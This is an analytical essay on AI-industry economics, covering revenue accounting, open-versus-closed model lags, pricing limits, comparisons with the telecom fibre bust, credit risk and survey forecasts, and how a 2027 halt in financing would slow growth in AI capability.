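Sales through cloud companies' online marketplaces also make AI companies' revenue harder to compare. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic records these sales gross, counting the full price the customer pays as revenue and the marketplace's share as a cost. If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $15, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue. A developer that recorded only the $85 it received would look smaller with the same business.

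Some of the money that AI companies pay each other comes from investors, not customers. Anthropic's customers covered its operating costs, including computing, in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's reported margin is right, it had costs of about $2.22 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter, so investors had to cover more than half of any costs it paid in cash. The cloud companies can count OpenAI's payments as revenue, but they can't rely on that income unless investors keep funding OpenAI or its customers start paying enough to cover its costs.

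## Can AI keep improving while investors lose money?

AI can keep improving while investors lose money. Competition could cause both, since rival companies build better models to win customers and then cut prices to keep them. But losses large enough to deter lenders would eventually slow AI progress, because better models need more chips and companies increasingly borrow to buy them.

### Four cases

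In this table, fast capability growth means that METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every four months through 2028, and slow growth means that the doubling time goes back to seven months or more.

| Capability | Returns | What would produce this |
|---|---|---|
| Rises fast | Last | The leaders keep an edge on valuable work, or computing stays so scarce that its owners can charge a lot for it |
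| Rises fast | Don't last | Rivals match each new model within months, and customers get most of the benefit through lower prices |
| Rises slowly | Last | Developers spend less on training and keep selling today's models to firms that have barely begun to use them |
| Rises slowly | Don't last | Customers buy less than expected, and companies can't repay what they borrowed for data centres |

The journalist Derek Thompson leans towards expecting both fast AI progress and good returns for investors. He lost confidence that AI is a bubble because revenue is growing at a historic rate alongside spending, whereas in earlier technology booms it came too late. He adds that the payments firm Stripe has never seen a generation of companies grow revenue as quickly. Such revenue growth is better evidence of demand than of profit.

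The economist Paul Krugman expects AI to be impressive but to earn its makers disappointing profits. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, Krugman (2026) mainly blames competition from Chinese models that are less powerful but much cheaper and good enough for business.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees danger whether AI succeeds or fails, according to 财联社's *AI究竟是福是祸？* (2026), a Chinese news report. If AI disappoints, today's investments won't earn what investors expect. If it succeeds, it could take so many jobs that consumers spend less and the economy falls into recession, which would hurt AI companies' customers. Slok described both as risks but predicted neither.

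Few commentators expect slow progress with lasting returns. The forecasting firm Capital Economics comes closest, though its forecast is about investment rather than capability. It expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028. *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the firm thinks the US would probably avoid a recession if demand for AI services holds up. Surviving companies could then sell existing models while spending less on new chips. That wouldn't necessarily help people who buy shares today. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports that the firm expects the S&P 500 index of large US companies to end 2027 12% below its early November level.

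### What a leading company can charge

A better model earns more only if customers can't get something nearly as good elsewhere. The most its developer can charge for a job is

highest price = rival's price + extra value of the better model to the customer

Suppose the best model does a job worth $100 to a client, and a rival charges $20 for a slightly worse result worth $90. The leader can't charge more than $30, or the client would be better off with the rival. If both models improve and their results are worth $200 and $190, the limit is still $30, and the client gets nearly all of the improvement. But if the rival's model can't do the job at all, the leader can charge up to $200. Profits therefore depend on how much work only the leader's model can do, and for how long.

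The lead over other large developers is short. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI and Anthropic between them have released a model every 51 days on average since the first dependable AI agents appeared.

Open-weight models are a bigger threat to prices. Anyone can download them, so many companies can run the same model and compete on price. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its developer released the weights in November. Epoch AI finds a similar lag, averaging four months since January.

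Open models also seem to be catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first model that reasoned at length before answering, then 4.8 months to match Anthropic's first strong agent and six months to match OpenAI's. The comparisons used different tests for each period.

These figures probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, so their models may do better on it than on real work. For a customer with unusual problems, the closed models' lead may be nearly twice as long as it is on public tests.

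Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. For tasks that take a person less than eight hours, either kind of model is good enough. Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. At those rates the gap would disappear in about 11 months, but trends fitted to so few models can change quickly, and Mozilla has long campaigned for open software.

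### Falling prices, ageing chips and lucky customers

Open models are already much cheaper than proprietary ones. In Mozilla's September comparison, one scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. So far, though, Anthropic has lost little revenue to price cuts and discounts, equal to only 3.5% of its third-quarter total. The argument that falling prices will hurt investors is therefore stronger for 2028 than for 2026.

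Chips are another weak point. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), an article on data centre finance, warns that chips lose value faster than their leases run out. If a tenant fails halfway through a lease, the owner may owe more on the chips than they are worth. For now, though, the shortage of computing power is keeping old chips valuable.

The case that customers will keep most of the gain is stronger. The LEAP panel estimates that chatbots are worth far more to Americans than most of them pay. Companies can benefit in the same way. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer that builds no models and owns no AI chips but buys software that reduces defects in its products. The article also cites a *Financial Times* survey in which 54% of 94 economists expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. Most of those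 countries have no frontier developer, so these economists must expect much of the gain to go to users.

Why would companies keep spending if so much of the benefit goes to others? Fortune (2026) describes a warning from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, that competition pushes AI companies to commit too much. The BIS used contest theory, the study of rivals who spend money to win a prize. In the simplest model, each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If n equal companies compete for a prize worth V, together they spend

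V × (n − 1)/n

Two companies competing for a $100 billion prize spend $50 billion between them, and four spend $75 billion. If the prize turns out to be worth only $70 billion, the four lose $5 billion as a group, even though each spent sensibly given what the others were doing. The research they paid for still exists, so AI can improve a great deal even if the companies lose money overall.

### What could protect profits

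Lower prices may attract enough new business to offset the lost revenue. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. When the price halves, revenue changes by a factor of 2^(ε − 1). At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much and revenue rises by 41%. At 0.7, they buy 1.6 times as much and revenue falls by 19%. AI use has grown rapidly as prices have fallen. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes twice as much text each day as OpenAI did for developers in late March. But the models were improving at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from lower prices. Profit also depends on running costs, which have to fall about as fast as the price.

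Some customers stay even when a rival scores higher. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but their firm still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. Anthropic also added more than $65 billion of annualised revenue while open models were catching up fastest. The newsletter Interconnects explains how both can happen. Once an open model can do a task, the task becomes very cheap, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable. Closed models can keep earning more this way as long as customers have more valuable tasks to give them, but a firm that only wants its invoices processed will eventually have no reason to pay for the best model.

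A shortage of computing power protects some investors at the expense of others. Open models need chips too, so when chips are scarce, their owners can charge high prices whichever model customers choose. This benefits cloud companies but raises costs for developers such as Anthropic. The protection also weakens as companies build more data centres, which they are all trying to do.

One defence is a lead that grows because AI speeds up research. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and its followers keep to the old pace, its lead should widen by a month's worth of ordinary progress every month. Released models show no sign of this. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on release, and its successor was 64 days behind. Followers may be keeping up by using the leaders' public models in their own research and training on their answers (distillation). The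 leaders may also be holding back their best work. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models, and METR's steeper trend depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. But a private model helps investors only if it leads to something customers will pay for.

The evidence that the leading AI companies will have high revenue over the next year or two is much stronger than the evidence that they will have high profits for a decade.

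### The telecom fibre bust

Fibre-optic cable was a useful technology that ruined many of its investors. In the late 1990s, American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay it, partly because people in the industry claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. Traffic was roughly doubling each year. Engineers also learned to send many more signals down each strand, so the cable already in the ground could carry far more than its builders had planned. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the biggest companies, went bankrupt in 2002. The internet kept growing, and later companies built businesses on the cheap capacity. Krugman (2025) argues in *Technology Bubbles* that a technology can transform the economy without enriching the businesses at the cutting edge.

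Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent their customers the money to buy equipment, and lost both the loans and the sales when those customers failed. The CFA Institute compares this with Nvidia's proposed $100 billion pledge to OpenAI, which would spend much of it on Nvidia's chips. Better algorithms could also get more work out of chips that companies already own, as better signalling did with fibre.

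The comparison with telecom does not hold for demand, because most of the fibre lay unused, whereas AI companies can't get enough computing. Anthropic's published accounts also show that its quarterly revenue rose 12-fold in a year, almost exactly the rate at which the telecom industry wrongly believed its traffic was growing.

Lending by suppliers may also be safer this time. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* reports that the economist Campbell Harvey told a University of Chicago panel that Nvidia's loans are small compared with its cash flow and its finances are much stronger than Lucent's were. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought that such lending keeps losses inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought it makes the system more fragile. Both can be right, because the lending can make a failure more likely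 while limiting who suffers from it.

AI investors are in one respect worse off than the telecom investors of the 1990s. Cable laid in 1999 was still useful 20 years later, so whoever bought it after the crash got a bargain. A crash in AI would leave behind buildings, power connections and better algorithms, but the chips would soon be outdated.

### Krugman's two walls

In October 2026, Krugman predicted that lenders and the public will force AI companies to postpone or cancel many of their planned data centres. He expects investment to slow greatly but not to end.

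His argument about lenders starts with the scale of the spending. Google and Microsoft could pay for the early data centres out of their profits, but those profits can't cover the current plans. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites estimates suggesting that companies would supply $1.4 trillion of their own money by 2028, out of nearly $3 trillion in expected spending, leaving more than half for others to finance.

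Krugman thinks lenders have begun to doubt that they will get this money back. He cites credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's failure to pay. If the insurance costs a share s of the debt each year and lenders expect to recover a share R after a default, the implied chance of default is roughly s/(1 − R) a year. For example, a price of 3% and a recovery of 40% imply about 5% a year. This somewhat overstates the risk because insurers want a profit. Swap prices have risen sharply since the summer for several AI companies, most of all for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Oracle has also come under strain.

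The other barrier he identifies is local politics. Developers need permits, and large majorities of Americans oppose new data centres, both near their homes and anywhere in the country. New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large data centres. In New Mexico, officials have repeatedly refused permits for a gas pipeline that would power an enormous Oracle project.

The best reply is that the borrowers in trouble aren't doing most of the spending. A stress test published by Chicago Booth found that debt at the five largest cloud companies remains manageable by ordinary measures, though many investors' apparently separate holdings depend on the same future demand for AI. According to PREA Quarterly, investors treat the bonds for Meta's Hyperion data centre more like government debt than like a bet on AI. About three weeks after Krugman's article, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion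 from the public, which suggests the market hadn't run out of money. JPMorgan's economists expect only a "benign slowdown" in AI spending in 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026).

The companies' plans alone don't rebut Krugman's forecast, because he predicts that the plans will fail. But the evidence so far supports a narrower version of his forecast, in which weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave cut back and the richest companies keep spending. Local opposition could still delay the richest companies, because they need permits too. Krugman gives no date or amount, so if spending grows more slowly than planned, it will be hard to say whether he was right.

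### What economists and fund managers fear

The *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth business school regularly survey academic macroeconomists. In the round dated 30 November 2026, the economists expected growth to continue. They most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and picked a collapse in AI-related spending as its likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). These surveys are small, with 47 responses in the June round, according to Kent Clark Center's *Survey 21* (2026).

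The answer about causes is conditional on a recession, so an economist could think AI spending is the most likely trigger and still consider a collapse unlikely in the next two years. Econbrowser adds that a fall in AI spending would be hard to tell apart from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the S&P 500's value.

Fund managers gave similar answers. In Bank of America's July survey, 48% named AI spending by the big cloud companies as the most likely source of a crisis in credit markets, according to Webull's *Why Fund Managers Now Fear AI Capex More Than Iran, Tariffs*, but only 2% expected a sharp global downturn within a year. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, cite a figure of almost 40% from a Bank of America survey, so the result varies between survey rounds or questions.

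Other polls also rank AI investment high among the risks. Bursa's *The Biggest Risks to the US Economy in 2026* reports that chief economists at US financial firms ranked a correction in AI investment as the top risk in a mid-year survey. The 151 business economists in NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) remained optimistic about AI and productivity in September, but were paying more attention to the risks of financing AI.

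In a January poll reported in the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience but Remain Concerned about Asset Prices, Debt* (2026), 52% of chief economists expected US AI stocks to fall over the next year and 40% expected them to rise. In September, the forum's respondents were still worried about falling asset prices and uncertain about AI investment, according to its *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026). None of these polls gives a probability that AI investment will stop in 2027, which a forecaster of AI capability would need.

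### If the money stopped in 2027

If financing stopped, AI would not be affected immediately, because companies would finish most of the data centres that already had funding and chips, and existing ones would keep running. The effect on capability depends on when computing power stops growing.

A rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from growth in computing power and half from better algorithms, and that the time horizon follows the two together. If computing power stops growing, progress runs at half speed, and the horizon doubles every eight months instead of every four. Starting from 40 hours in December 2026, this gives:

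| When computing power stops growing | 50% time horizon in December 2028 |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | 2,560 hours, or about 15 months of human work |
| December 2027 | about 905 hours, or five months |
| June 2027 | about 540 hours, or three months |

Even with the earliest stop, AI would still be able to do software tasks that take a person a month by late 2027. A stop matters much more for tasks that take a person a year, which AI would be able to do in 2028 without a stop and in 2030 with the June stop. Capital Economics expects investment to fall only in 2028, so on its timetable most of the effect on capability would come after that year.

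Progress could slow by more than half, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. It could slow by less if companies moved chips from customers to research. If lenders withdrew while customers still wanted more AI, companies would need their chips to serve paying customers, leaving fewer for research. If customers lost interest instead, computing would become cheap, but fewer companies could afford researchers to use it.

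The main surveys only loosely accounted for a halt in financing. AI Impacts told respondents to assume no major disruptions when estimating when HLMI would arrive, but it isn't clear whether a credit crisis would count as one. LEAP's panellists could consider a credit crisis when forecasting the time horizon, but they weren't asked how much it would matter. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, which can have the same effect as a shortage of money. Lifland and colleagues excluded only a deliberate slowdown from their dates for 2027, but several of their methods extend trends from years when computing power was growing quickly.

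Someone who sees a 20% chance that computing power stops growing in June 2027 can subtract 20% of the 2.25 doublings that would be lost, or 0.45 of a doubling. That lowers a central forecast of the horizon for the end of 2028 by about 27%, from 2,560 hours to about 1,870. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of four would lower it much more, to about 430 hours.
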